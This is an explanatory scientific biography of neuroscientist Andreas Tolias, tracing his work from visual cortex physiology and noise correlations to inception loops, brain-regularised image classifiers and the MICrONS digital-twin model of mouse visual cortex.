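# Andreas Tolias: a scientific biography, from visual neuroscience to NeuroAI and AI safety

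## Training in visual neuroscience and the first decade at Baylor

Andreas Tolias is a neuroscientist at Stanford University who studies how the brain turns visual input into perception. His laboratory records the activity of many brain cells at once in mice and monkeys and trains artificial neural networks to predict it. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, mostly know him for the later part of his career. He co-directs the Enigma Project, a Stanford effort to build a large computer model of the mouse and primate brain, and he argues that comparing brains with machines can make AI better understood and safer. According to a Stanford University profile, his aim is AI that is "smarter, more robust, trustworthy, and efficient". The Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D* also lists "inherently interpretable", meaning that people could follow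 how the AI arrives at its answers.

Before all this came some twenty years of laboratory work on vision, most of it without any reference to AI.

### Career

The dates below come from his own curriculum vitae, IMBB-FORTH's *Biographical Sketch*, a form for US grant applications that a Greek research institute hosts.

| Years | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | University of Cambridge | B.A. and M.A. in natural sciences |
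| 1991–1992 | Harvard University | Research assistant |
| 1993–1994 | Harvard University, applied sciences | Research fellow |
| 1994–2000 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Ph.D. in neuroscience |
| 2000–2006 | Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Tübingen | Postdoctoral fellow |
| 2006–2013 | Baylor College of Medicine, Houston | Assistant professor |
| 2013–2018 | Baylor College of Medicine | Associate professor |
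| 2018–2024 | Baylor College of Medicine | Professor |
| 2024– | Stanford University | Professor of ophthalmology |

Tolias's first post at Harvard was with John Dowling, a specialist on the retina. While in Houston, Tolias also held appointments at Rice University, at first in applied mathematics and from 2013 in electrical and computational engineering. In 2016 he founded a centre for neuroscience and artificial intelligence at Baylor.

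### Basic concepts

Neurons are cells that signal to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Most neurons in the visual system respond to only a small part of the scene, called the neuron's receptive field. The visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sight, has many areas. V1 is the first to receive signals from the eyes, and V4 receives them at a later stage.

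Physiologists record single neurons mainly with electrodes or two-photon imaging. An electrode is a fine wire that picks up the spikes of cells near its tip, and a tetrode is a bundle of four such wires, which makes it easier to tell neighbouring cells apart. Two-photon imaging uses a microscope and fluorescent markers to record many neurons in a living brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is much coarser because it measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of large numbers of neurons.

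An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from other units and passes on a result, and training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. NeuroAI research uses such networks to model brains and uses knowledge of brains to improve AI.

### MIT: receptive fields around eye movements

Tolias did his doctoral research in the laboratory of Peter Schiller, who was best known for work on how the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, controls eye movements, according to The Transmitter's *Remembering Peter Schiller, principled pioneer of vision research*. Schiller's autobiographical chapter, *Peter H. Schiller*, lists Tolias among the students who earned doctorates with research done in the laboratory, as does the academic genealogy site Neurotree, which lists him as a graduate student under *Peter H. Schiller*.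 Schiller writes in his chapter that his students did much of their thesis work independently.

The laboratory had been studying V4 since the 1980s. Schiller's group removed the area in monkeys and found only minor losses of colour vision, although many researchers then thought that V4 specialised in colour. The animals had far more trouble picking out a target that was smaller or fainter than the objects around it. Single-cell recordings also showed that a V4 neuron's response to a stimulus depended on whether the monkey was attending to it.

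Tolias studied saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make from one point to the next. Physiologists usually map a receptive field while the animal holds its gaze still, by presenting a small probe at many positions and counting the spikes evoked at each. In *Eye movements modulate visual receptive fields of V4 neurons*, Tolias (2001), working with Tirin Moore, Stelios Smirnakis, Schiller and others, made such maps around the time of a saccade. In macaque monkeys, the receptive fields shrank and shifted towards the target before the eyes began to move. The proposed benefit was that more of V4's capacity goes to the place the animal is about to look at, which could help it choose targets and analyse the scene faster. Tolias later wrote in a summary for IMBB-FORTH that the result does not fit the idea that the cortex handles sensory and motor information separately.

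Other recordings from V4 pointed to a different effect, "remapping", in which a neuron begins to respond to the place where its receptive field will land after the eye movement. Hartmann, Zirnsak and colleagues (2017), in *Two Types of Receptive Field Dynamics in Area V4*, looked for both effects in the same data. They recorded from a macaque with an array of 96 electrodes, 71 of which gave usable responses. They flashed a small white disk at one of 70 positions just before a saccade, whereas the probes in the 2001 experiment had stayed on the screen throughout the movement.

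The early part of the response showed the same effects as in 2001, but more weakly. Receptive fields shrank by 14.5 per cent, about four fifths of the shrinkage reported in 2001. They shifted towards the target by an average of 0.41 degrees of visual angle, which was 38 per cent of the earlier shift when both are measured relative to receptive field size. Moore is an author of both papers, so the check was not fully independent.

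The late part of the response looked like remapping, with an average shift of 1.75 degrees towards the future position. Hartmann and colleagues were cautious about this result because their fitted receptive fields explained on average only 13 per cent of the variation in the late responses, compared with 86 per cent in the early ones, and because a fading glow on the screen could have stimulated the neurons after the eyes had landed. This data set therefore supports the shrinking and shifting that Tolias described better than it supports remapping, at least for flashed spots and instructed eye movements.

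*Feature-selective responses in macaque visual cortex follow eye movements during natural vision* reports on a harder test, natural viewing. Researchers recorded from six visual areas in 13 monkeys as they looked freely at thousands of photographs, across 4.6 million fixations. The recordings gave only limited evidence that neurons respond in advance to the features that will fall in their future receptive fields. This result bears more on remapping than on the shift towards the target, but it suggests that some effects found with spots on a plain screen may play a small part in everyday vision.

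### Tübingen: adaptation and electrical stimulation

In 2000 Tolias moved to Tübingen to work with Nikos Logothetis. MIT's obituary *Professor Emeritus Peter Schiller, a pioneer researcher of the visual system* names Logothetis as one of Schiller's former postdoctoral researchers. They continued to collaborate after Logothetis left for Germany. According to Schiller, Logothetis built one of the largest neuroscience laboratories in the world there and became a leading expert on fMRI.

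Two papers from 2005 show how Tolias used this opportunity. One returned to V4, whose neurons generally respond about equally to movement in any direction. Physiologists had established this by showing moving stimuli after a period without movement. *Neurons in macaque area V4 acquire directional tuning after adaptation* (2005) tested V4 neurons after adaptation, or prolonged exposure to one stimulus, in this case motion. (People can experience motion adaptation by watching a waterfall for a minute, after which the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards.) After adaptation, neurons that had shown no directional preference responded more strongly to some directions than to others.

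The finding complicates labelling a neuron by what it responds to, since the label can depend on what the animal saw a moment earlier. This matters outside the laboratory, where animals always see one thing after another. Tolias made this point in the IMBB-FORTH sketch, where he presents both V4 studies as evidence for a dynamic view of the cortex.

Neuroscientists had long passed small currents through electrodes to test whether activity at a given spot causes a behaviour, but they could not see which other neurons the current activated. A change in behaviour might therefore have originated some distance from the electrode. In the second paper, *Mapping cortical activity elicited with electrical microstimulation using FMRI in the macaque*, Tolias, Fahad Sultan and colleagues (2005), including Schiller, stimulated a monkey's brain inside an fMRI scanner and mapped the response. The Max Planck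 Society's *New procedure reveals the secrets of the brain* credits Tolias and Sultan, working under Logothetis, with the first such technique for primates. In V1 the activity spread further around the electrode than the researchers had expected. The method could also trace connections in a living animal, because areas that receive signals from the stimulated spot become active too.

### Noise correlations

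A neuron in V1 responds somewhat differently each time a monkey sees the same picture. If two neurons' responses tend to rise above and fall below their averages together, their variability is shared. The noise correlation, r, measures this shared variability. It is 0 when the two neurons vary independently and 1 when their responses rise and fall exactly together.

The size of r matters to anyone who wants to know how much a group of neurons can tell the rest of the brain. Suppose that N neurons all carry the same signal, that each response has variance σ², and that every pair has noise correlation r. The variance of their sum is Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

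σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r]

With 100 neurons and r = 0.1, this comes to 0.109σ², about what nine independent neurons would give. With r = 0.01 it is 0.0199σ², about what fifty would give. As N grows, the variance approaches rσ², so at r = 0.1 no number of neurons can bring it below a tenth of a single cell's variance. The formula is only a guide to how much correlations can matter, because real neurons differ in what they respond to, and a decoder that weights them well can sometimes cancel part of the shared noise.

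Earlier experiments had commonly found noise correlations of 0.1 or more between nearby neurons. The usual explanation was that neighbours receive many of the same inputs and so inherit the same random fluctuations. In 2010 Alexander Ecker, Tolias and four colleagues, including Logothetis and the computational neuroscientist Matthias Bethge, published *Decorrelated neuronal firing in cortical microcircuits* in *Science*. They had recorded from V1 in awake macaques with tetrodes implanted for long periods, a technique Tolias had adapted for monkeys a few years before. The average noise correlation was about 0.01, and it stayed very low even for neighbouring neurons with similar preferences. Either such neurons share far fewer inputs than people had assumed, or the circuit actively cancels the shared fluctuations.

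Not everyone accepted that the older figures were wrong. In a 2011 review, the physiologists Marlene Cohen and Adam Kohn pointed out that measured correlations depend on how strongly the neurons fire, how long the experimenter counts spikes, and how well the software assigns each spike to the right cell. Low firing rates and short counting windows lower the measured correlation, while changes in the animal's internal state raise it.

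Tolias's group followed up the last of these. *State Dependence of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, a 2014 paper listed in Exaly's *Andreas Savas Tolias publications by year*, compared awake and anaesthetised monkeys. Under anaesthesia, slow waves of activity across the whole population of neurons raised the correlations, and accounting for these waves removed most of the difference between the two states. VIICTR's *Andreas Tolias to Neurons*, a publication list from a Texas research directory, includes a 2018 paper whose title gives its main result: *Attentional fluctuations induce shared variability in macaque primary visual cortex*.

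So r probably has no single correct value for V1. The near-zero figure comes from awake monkeys holding their gaze on a point, and it shows that shared wiring alone need not produce large correlations. In the IMBB-FORTH sketch, Tolias interprets increases in correlation as reflecting meaningful internal signals, such as attention, that the experimenter has not measured. If he is right, some of what physiologists had been averaging away as noise is information about what the brain is doing.

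### Larger recordings

Studying shared activity requires recording many neurons at once, and the Baylor laboratory devoted much of its early effort to making this possible. An ordinary two-photon microscope steers its beam with moving parts, whose inertia limits its scanning speed. Changing depth is even slower, at about ten times a second, because the whole objective lens has to move. The laboratory built a microscope that could jump directly between chosen points in three dimensions and follow about 500 neurons, every cell in a small block of mouse cortex.

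Recording more neurons also made the correlations between them harder to estimate. The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of that number, so 100 neurons make 4,950 pairs and 500 make 124,750. In a limited recording, many of the estimated correlations will arise by chance. In 2015, Dimitri Yatsenko, Tolias and colleagues published a better way to estimate them.

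Using these recordings, Emmanouil Froudarakis, Tolias and colleagues reported in 2014 that natural scenes evoke a sparser pattern of activity in mouse V1, in which a smaller set of neurons responds reliably. The sparseness was caused by the scenes' complex structure, which makes edges and objects recognisable. A simple statistical procedure could also work out more easily from the sparser pattern what the mouse had been looking at. Also in 2014, Jacob Reimer and colleagues found that small changes in a mouse's pupil track rapid switches in the state of its cortex, even when the animal is awake and sitting quietly. The pupil thus gave the laboratory an outward sign of one of the internal signals it had been looking for.

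Tolias had trained in recording one neuron at a time. By the middle of the decade, he could record hundreds together, and he analyzed the activity of the population as a whole.

### Cell types and Patch-seq

These recordings could not show how the circuit was built. Electrodes in particular do not reveal what type of neuron they are recording from. The aim of separate work at Baylor was to list the neuron types and find out which connect to which.

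For *Principles of Connectivity among Morphologically Defined Cell Types in Adult Neocortex* (*Science*, 2015), Xiaolong Jiang and colleagues recorded from up to eight neurons at a time in slices of mouse cortex, using a separate glass pipette for each. They made one cell fire, checked whether any of the others responded, and later stained the cells to see their shapes. The team tested more than 11,000 pairs and sorted the interneurons, whose connections stay local, into 15 types. A few rules accounted for most of the connections among them. Alison Barth and other specialists replied in the same journal that the data added substantially to knowledge but did not completely describe the circuit. Tolias's summary for IMBB-FORTH likewise says that a full census "remains elusive".

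Besides shape and electrical behaviour, researchers can classify a neuron by the genes it is using, which they identify by sequencing the cell's RNA. They had usually applied these methods to different cells, so nobody could be sure that a type defined by its genes matched a type defined by its shape. Patch-seq, which Cathryn Cadwell, Tolias and colleagues described in 2016, combines the methods in one neuron. The experimenter attaches a pipette to the cell and records its electrical responses, then draws the cell's contents up through the same pipette and sequences the RNA. A dye left in the cell can reveal its shape.

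The technique became part of a much larger project, a cell atlas of the primary motor cortex in mice, marmosets and humans. A US consortium that included Tolias published the atlas in 2021. The paper's abstract reports compelling evidence that differences in gene activity underlie differences in the physiology and anatomy of neurons.

### Awards and grants

Building microscopes and cataloguing cells can take years to produce publishable results, and Tolias received several awards meant for work of that kind. Early in his time at Baylor, he received a Beckman Young Investigator award (2008–2011) and a McKnight Scholar award (2010–2013). The most prestigious was the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award (2011–2016), which supports individual scientists with unusually ambitious ideas. VIICTR's *Andreas Tolias* lists a grant project titled "Dissecting the Fabric of the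 Cerebral Cortex" that started the same year. He received an NIH EUREKA award, for unconventional research, in 2013 and a second McKnight award, for memory and cognitive disorders, in 2016. Baylor gave him an endowed chair in 2017.

A speaker's biography from his Baylor years, VIB Conferences' *Andreas Tolias*, still describes him mainly as a researcher studying cortical circuits in mice and monkeys. It also mentions that his group was working to apply the computations of those circuits to machine learning.

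## Inception loops and the attempt to make machine vision more brain-like

### The Baylor centre

Tolias based his machine-learning work at his Center for Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence, which Baylor College of Medicine describes as a strategic research centre within its neuroscience department. In March 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, awarded a $21 million contract to a team under Tolias. The team wanted to find the computational building blocks of the brain and use them to make smarter learning machines (Gutierrez, 2016, *Unlocking the secrets of the brain's intelligence to develop smarter technologies*). Some of the centre's papers use neural networks to explain brain recordings, while others use brain recordings to improve neural networks.

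The laboratory turned to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, because older models of V1 were too simple. A standard model gives each pixel a weight, adds up the weighted pixels and converts the sum into a firing rate. It predicts responses to natural photographs poorly because most cortical neurons combine the parts of an image in more complicated ways. A convolutional neural network applies the same small filters across the image and passes the results to further layers of filters. By 2019 several groups had shown that such networks predicted the responses of neurons in the visual cortex better than the older models.

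Tolias's close collaborators in this work included Fabian Sinz, Matthias Bethge and Xaq Pitkow. Sinz specialises in machine learning. In 2019 he led a research group at the University of Tübingen and was an adjunct assistant professor at Baylor, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Deep neural networks uncover what brains likes to see*. He was the first author of a 2018 paper on predicting the activity of large populations of mouse neurons, and the laboratory built on its network design. Bethge, also at Tübingen, had worked with Tolias on noise correlations. He studied where machine vision differs from human vision, and was one of the researchers who reported in 2019 that standard image classifiers rely too much on texture. Pitkow, a theoretical neuroscientist, held posts at Baylor and in electrical and computer engineering at Rice University.

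Jacob Reimer, a physiologist at Baylor, worked on recordings from awake mice. His 2014 finding that pupil size tracks the state of the cortex also helped the modellers. Part of a neuron's response depends on the animal's state, and a network cannot predict that part from a photograph alone. The laboratory could film the pupil and give the network pupil size as another input.

VIICTR lists papers that Tolias wrote with Sinz, Pitkow and Reimer as late as 2026, and with Bethge as late as 2024.

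### How an inception loop works

Physiologists have long looked for the stimulus that a neuron responds to most strongly, but they cannot try every image. Even a small grey picture of 64 by 36 pixels has 2,304 values to vary. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) used a model of an animal's neurons to search for these stimuli, then tested the results in the animal. They named the method after Christopher Nolan's film *Inception*.

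On the first day they recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five awake mice with two-photon imaging. Each mouse viewed 5,000 natural photographs once and another 100 ten times, for half a second each time. With the blank gaps, this took about an hour and a half. The repeated photographs showed how much each neuron's response to the same image varied.

Overnight, the team trained a network to predict the responses. It had three convolutional layers, which all the neurons shared, and a separate final stage for each neuron that combined the features found at that neuron's receptive field. One added component shifted the receptive fields to follow the mouse's eye, because training a mouse to hold its gaze is impractical. Another scaled the predictions according to pupil size and running speed. For m neurons with recorded responses r and predicted responses r̂, training minimised

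(1/m) Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ log r̂ᵢ)

Each term is smallest when the prediction matches the recording. The network reached 77.8 per cent of the maximum accuracy possible given the neurons' variability. The team estimated that maximum by predicting each response from the same neuron's other responses to the same photograph.

Next came the search for each chosen neuron's most exciting input, or MEI. If f(x) is the predicted response of one neuron to image x, the MEI is the x that makes f(x) as large as possible. The team began with random noise and calculated the gradient ∇f(x), which gives the effect on the predicted response of slightly brightening each pixel. They then changed the image in that direction:

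x ← x + η∇f(x)

Here η is the step size. They repeated this step until the image settled. To suppress fine speckle, they blurred the image after each step and averaged the gradient over four separately trained networks.

An image with more contrast often excites a neuron more, so images need equal contrast to be compared fairly. Walker and colleagues adjusted all the images to the same average brightness and contrast after the search. The MEIs they showed are therefore approximations, because the best image at one contrast may not be the best at another.

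Over the following days they used a three-dimensional map of the tissue to find the same neurons again, and showed the mice the new images.

### What the neurons preferred

Textbooks describe the ideal stimulus for a V1 neuron as a Gabor pattern, a small patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its edges:

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) cos(2π(x cos θ + y sin θ)/λ + φ)

The parameters set the patch's size (σ), the orientation and width of its stripes (θ and λ) and their position (φ). This description goes back to 1959, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons in the cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular orientations.

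The mouse MEIs looked different, and many had sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes or irregular dotted textures. Walker and colleagues tested whether the neurons preferred them by comparing each MEI with four alternatives: the neuron's receptive field according to a linear model, the best Gabor pattern, the best patch from 5,000 new photographs, and the whole photograph that patch came from.

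| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the MEI | Significantly more to the MEI | Significantly more to the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 (five mice) | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 (one mouse) | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph patch | 150 (one mouse) | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph | 150 (one mouse) | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patterns is clear, though it comes from a single mouse. The team first kept cells that both the deep network and a linear model predicted reasonably well, then took the 150 per mouse for which the deep network had the largest advantage over the linear model. This favours neurons that a linear model fits badly, so the proportions in the table probably do not hold for V1 as a whole.

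An MEI shows only the peak of a neuron's preferences. When the team used MEIs and linear receptive fields as simple filters to predict responses to ordinary photographs, the linear receptive fields did better. The neurons' preferred features do occur in ordinary photographs, and the best patches often closely resembled the MEIs, but on average only 1.6 per cent of photographs produced more than half the response that the MEI did.

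The textbook account fits monkeys better than mice. In a 2024 paper, Fu, Tolias and colleagues reported that MEIs for macaque V1 were mostly Gabor-like. In mice, they found that a neuron's preferred orientation could differ by up to 90 degrees between parts of its receptive field. They tested this with patches of moving stripes, so the evidence for complex preferences in mice does not depend entirely on images generated by a network. They suggest that complex features appear earlier in the mouse visual system, and that this may let it extract useful information faster but in a less general way.

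Tolias valued the model as much as this finding. He called it an avatar of the visual system and said in Baylor College of Medicine's announcement that "we can perform essentially unlimited experiments on it". His group later used inception loops for harder questions than which single image excites a neuron most. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used them to study invariance, the range of changes to an image that leave a neuron's response the same.

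### The argument for learning from brains

Also in 2019, Sinz, Pitkow, Reimer, Bethge and Tolias published *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* in *Neuron*. It starts from a familiar weakness of neural networks, which can do very well on images like the ones they were trained on but fail on images that differ in ways a person would hardly notice.

Their explanation is that the training data alone do not determine what a network learns. Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass. One network could classify the photographs by the animal's shape and another by the grass, and both would get every answer right. Their answers would differ only for a photograph of, say, a cow on a beach. The researchers use the term "inductive bias" for whatever favours one such solution over another, including the network's architecture and the rule by which training adjusts it.

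Animals cope with large changes in lighting, viewpoint and background, so their brains presumably have good inductive biases. Neuroscientists do not know the brain's circuits in enough detail to copy them, so the proposal was to copy the brain's responses instead. Engineers would train a network to classify images and also to represent them as the visual cortex does. The second requirement would rule out many of the solutions that generalise badly.

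A network could match the cortex on the photographs used in the experiment and still differ from it on others, just as two classifiers can agree on every training label and still disagree on new images. But a recording contains much more information than a label such as "cow", because it gives the responses of hundreds or thousands of neurons to the photograph. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is enough to make a network generalise better.

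### A test with mouse data

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried this with recordings from mouse V1, about 8,000 neurons at a time. For each of the roughly 12.5 million pairs among 5,000 photographs, they calculated S, the similarity between the two patterns of neural activity, on a scale from −1 to 1. Responses to a single showing were too noisy, so they used a network's predicted responses to each photograph instead.

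They then trained a standard image classifier, ResNet18, on grey versions of the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories. The quantity to minimise had an extra term:

L = L_task + α[arctanh(S_CNN) − arctanh(S_neural)]²

L_task is the usual penalty for wrong classifications. The added term penalizes differences between how similar two photographs are inside the classifier (S_CNN) and how similar they are in the mouse cortex (S_neural), so the classifier did not have to reproduce any individual neuron's activity. The constant α sets this term's weight, and the arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1.

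With the strongest random noise added to the test pictures, the brain-trained classifier was right about 50 per cent of the time and the ordinary one about 20 per cent, though the brain-trained classifier was a little less accurate on clean pictures. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on a shuffled version of the mouse similarities and on similarities taken from VGG19, another image network, but these helped less. Similarities calculated from the raw recordings did not bring the same improvement, so the method depended on having a good model of the mouse's neurons.

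The team also measured adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand small changes designed to cause an error. For each of 1,000 pictures, they searched for the smallest change that made the classifier wrong. They defined the size of a change as the most it altered any one pixel. The larger the change needed to cause an error, the more robust the classifier.

| Training method | Median smallest change |
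|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0025 |
| With VGG19 similarities | 0.0028 |
| With shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| With mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

The mouse data gave the best result of the first four, but the shuffled data produced more than half of that gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from adding a constraint, whether or not it reflected how a mouse sees. Adversarial training, the leading defence at the time, includes misleading pictures in the training set. It was more than eight times as effective. Li and colleagues argued that it takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the type of change used in training, whereas their own method was not tailored to any attack. They proposed combining the two.

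### A test with monkey data

In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained one network to classify images and predict neural responses at the same time. Both tasks used the same early layers, so the neural data could influence the features available for classification.

The recordings covered 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques, which viewed about 24,000 photographs. As in the mouse study, the team first trained a network to predict these neurons and then used its predictions as training material. For classification they used grey pictures from Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 categories. They combined the two tasks in a single loss:

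L_class/σ_c² + L_neural/(2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

The values σ_c and σ_n set the balance between the tasks, and training adjusted them along with the network. Without the logarithms, training could reduce the loss simply by making both values very large.

Safarani and colleagues tested the network on 14 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity, none of which had appeared in training. On 9 of the 14, it did better than a network trained only to classify. The gains were mainly on noise, blur and digital distortions such as compression, with no overall gain on weather effects such as fog. Training with shuffled neural data brought no benefit. This result is cleaner than the mouse study's and makes it more likely that the improvement came from something specific to V1. Versions of the network that better predicted the neurons' responses also tended to be more robust.

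For comparison, the team trained the shared layers of another network directly on distorted images. According to the paper's abstract, the monkey-trained network often came close to it. Training on distortions is simple and effective when engineers know which ones to expect, but it may not help with others, so brain data would be most valuable for distortions that nobody anticipated. Safarani and colleagues still described their networks as far behind human vision.

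Li and colleagues had written that the most important open question was which aspects of the neural responses made their method work. Safarani's team looked for an answer by reconstructing images from the activity of a shared layer while limiting each image's total contrast. Under this limit, the reconstruction concentrates contrast on whatever affects the layer most. The network trained on monkey data put more contrast in the parts of the picture that attract attention, including edges and the outlines of objects. This fits a theory that V1 helps to direct attention, but the analysis does not show that sensitivity to such regions caused the robustness.

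Both studies support a limited form of the 2019 argument, that neural data can change how a network generalises, sometimes for the better. The brain-trained network did not beat the strongest method of making networks robust in either study. Both used images no more than 64 pixels wide and networks that were already standard at the time, so the results may not carry over to large modern vision systems.

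### Work for DARPA

The Simons Foundation writes that Tolias has led research consortia funded by IARPA and by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but does not name the programmes. Baylor College of Medicine's *How we remember could help AI be less forgetful* lists DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme among the funders of a study he worked on about memory in neural networks. According to Stanford Bio-X, another DARPA programme, Neural Engineering System Design, funded the development of BISC, a paper-thin wireless brain implant that Tolias helped to test in the visual cortex.

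DARPA wrote in *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) that AI systems could not adapt to situations outside their training. Its Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) program was to draw on biology to build systems that keep learning while in use. A major obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Training a network on a new task changes the connections that the old task depended on, and the network often loses the old skill completely.

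Brains seem to protect memories partly by replaying the activity that accompanied the original experience. Engineers had already imitated this by storing old training data and mixing it with the new, but that can require a lot of storage. Gido van de Ven, a postdoctoral researcher in Tolias's lab, worked with Tolias and Hava Siegelmann on a network that generates its own substitutes for the old data. It produces abstract internal representations instead of detailed pictures, and Tolias said replaying just a few of them could be enough.

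Researchers were comparing such methods on tests that shared a name but differed greatly in difficulty. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias separated these tests into three types. Suppose that a network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 9. In task-incremental learning, the tester reveals which pair a digit belongs to, so the network only has to choose between two answers. In domain-incremental learning, the network does not need to know the pair, because the question is the same for all of them, such as whether the digit is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the network has to identify the digit from all ten. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review that van de Ven co-wrote, describes the three scenarios as widely used.

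## MICrONS and the digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

Inception loops could show what a neuron responded to, but not which other neurons it exchanged signals with. Tolias's 2016 contract with IARPA was for MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a project to determine both in the same piece of brain. According to a podcast from the Allen Institute in Seattle, which took part, the goal was to build AI models that recognise patterns and make inferences as brains do.

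The piece of brain was a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand. In 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had given almost the same experiment as an example of something impossible. It would produce the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and record the firing of all its neurons.

### One mouse, three institutions

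A neuron sends its spikes along an axon, a thin fibre that may branch many times, and receives signals mainly on shorter branches called dendrites. The contact between an axon and another cell is called a synapse. Mapping synapses requires an electron microscope, which works only on thin slices of dead tissue, so the team had to record the neurons' activity before mapping their connections.

| Institution | Task | Result |
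|---|---|---|
| Baylor College of Medicine | Recorded neurons while the mouse watched videos | About 75,900 neurons in V1 and three neighbouring areas |
| Allen Institute | Sliced and photographed the tissue | 95 million images |
| Princeton University | Aligned the images and reconstructed the cells with machine learning | About 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses |

The Allen Institute puts the data at 1.6 petabytes, or 1.6 million gigabytes. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) gives slightly higher figures of 524 million synapses and 2 petabytes of raw images.

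All of this came from one male mouse. The Baylor team operated on 31 animals, shortlisted eight and chose the one with the best combination of recovery, recording conditions and tissue quality. In March 2018 they recorded its neural activity in 14 two-photon imaging sessions. In each session the mouse was shown about 84 minutes of video, mostly ten-second clips from films, sports footage and computer-generated movement through a virtual world. The recordings covered only excitatory neurons, which raise the activity of the cells they contact.

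At the Allen Institute, a machine cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. Staff watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row would have interrupted the tracing of every fibre that passed through them. Five electron microscopes then imaged the slices for about six months. Experts matched about 15,400 recorded neurons to the finished map by hand, using blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks.

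Princeton's software traced dendrites well but made many mistakes with axons, which are thinner. It broke some axons into pieces and attached some pieces to the wrong cell. By September 2024 people and error-correcting programs had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 of about 84,000 separately identified neurons had proofread axons, under 2 per cent, and some of those were still incomplete. Bae and colleagues write that one axon needs 100 to 1,000 edits and that a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. At that rate an axon takes between a day and two weeks or so.

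MICrONS had therefore released a nearly complete map of where neurons receive signals, but a very incomplete one of where they send them.

### How the foundation model works

Each recording session was too short to show the mouse everything the team might later want to test. A model of its neurons would let them keep running tests after the animal was dead, but an hour or so of data is not much for training a large network. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, addressed this by pooling data from several mice. They based the approach on AI foundation models, which are trained on large, varied datasets and then adapted to new tasks with little extra data.

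They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice. They trained the part of the network shared by all the mice on data from eight of them, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas and more than 900 minutes of video. The clips included action films such as *Mad Max*. Tolias told Stanford's Nina Bai that "nobody makes Hollywood movies for mice" (*AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, 2025), but mice respond strongly to movement, although they see little detail.

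The network has four parts:

- **Perspective.** A camera tracks the mouse's pupil, and a small network converts the pupil's position into the rotation of the eye. The program then traces rays of light between the screen and the retina to work out which part of the video falls where.
- **Modulation.** Another small network takes in running speed, pupil size and the rate at which the pupil is changing. Its output represents how active and alert the mouse is.
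- **Core.** This is by far the largest part, and all the mice share it. Its first layers apply filters across both space and time, so they can respond to movement. Later layers keep a memory of earlier frames and add the signal about the animal's state. The result is 512 features at each point of the visual field.
- **Readout.** Each neuron has its own position in the visual field and its own 512 weights.

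If h is the list of feature values at a neuron's position, w its weights and b a constant, the predicted response is

r = exp(h · w + b)

The network thus stores what a neuron responds to (w) separately from where in the scene it responds (the position). The later study of wiring depended on this separation.

### How accurate it is

As in the 2019 inception-loop study, accuracy here is relative to the best that the neurons' variability allows. Wang and colleagues divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by an estimate of the highest correlation possible:

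CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

If a model reaches a correlation of 0.6 for a neuron whose ceiling is 0.8, for example, it scores 0.75.

Wang and colleagues first compared their network with the best earlier model of mouse responses to video, which Sinz, Tolias and others had published in 2018. When both were trained and tested on the same recordings from three mice, the new network scored 25 to 46 per cent higher. Most of its refinements contributed little. Removing the perspective component lowered accuracy by 2.3 per cent, and removing the modulation component lowered it by 2.8 per cent. Adding the attention mechanism found in large language models made almost no difference with the full data and reduced accuracy when the network had only a few minutes of training video. Wang and colleagues attribute the high performance mainly to the amount of data.

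The more important test was on mice whose data had not been used to train the core. The team froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to each of four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of natural video. As a baseline, they trained the whole network from scratch on each mouse's own data.

They also tested the model on kinds of stimuli absent from the training data: still photographs, drifting Gabor patterns, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. This test matters because earlier models trained on natural video had done poorly on artificial patterns, and most of what physiologists know about V1 comes from experiments with such patterns.

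| Test | Trained on one mouse | With the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Video needed for a median score above 0.65 on new natural clips | More than 60 minutes | Less than 30 minutes |
| Video needed for a median score of about 0.55 on Gabor patterns | More than 60 minutes | 16 minutes |
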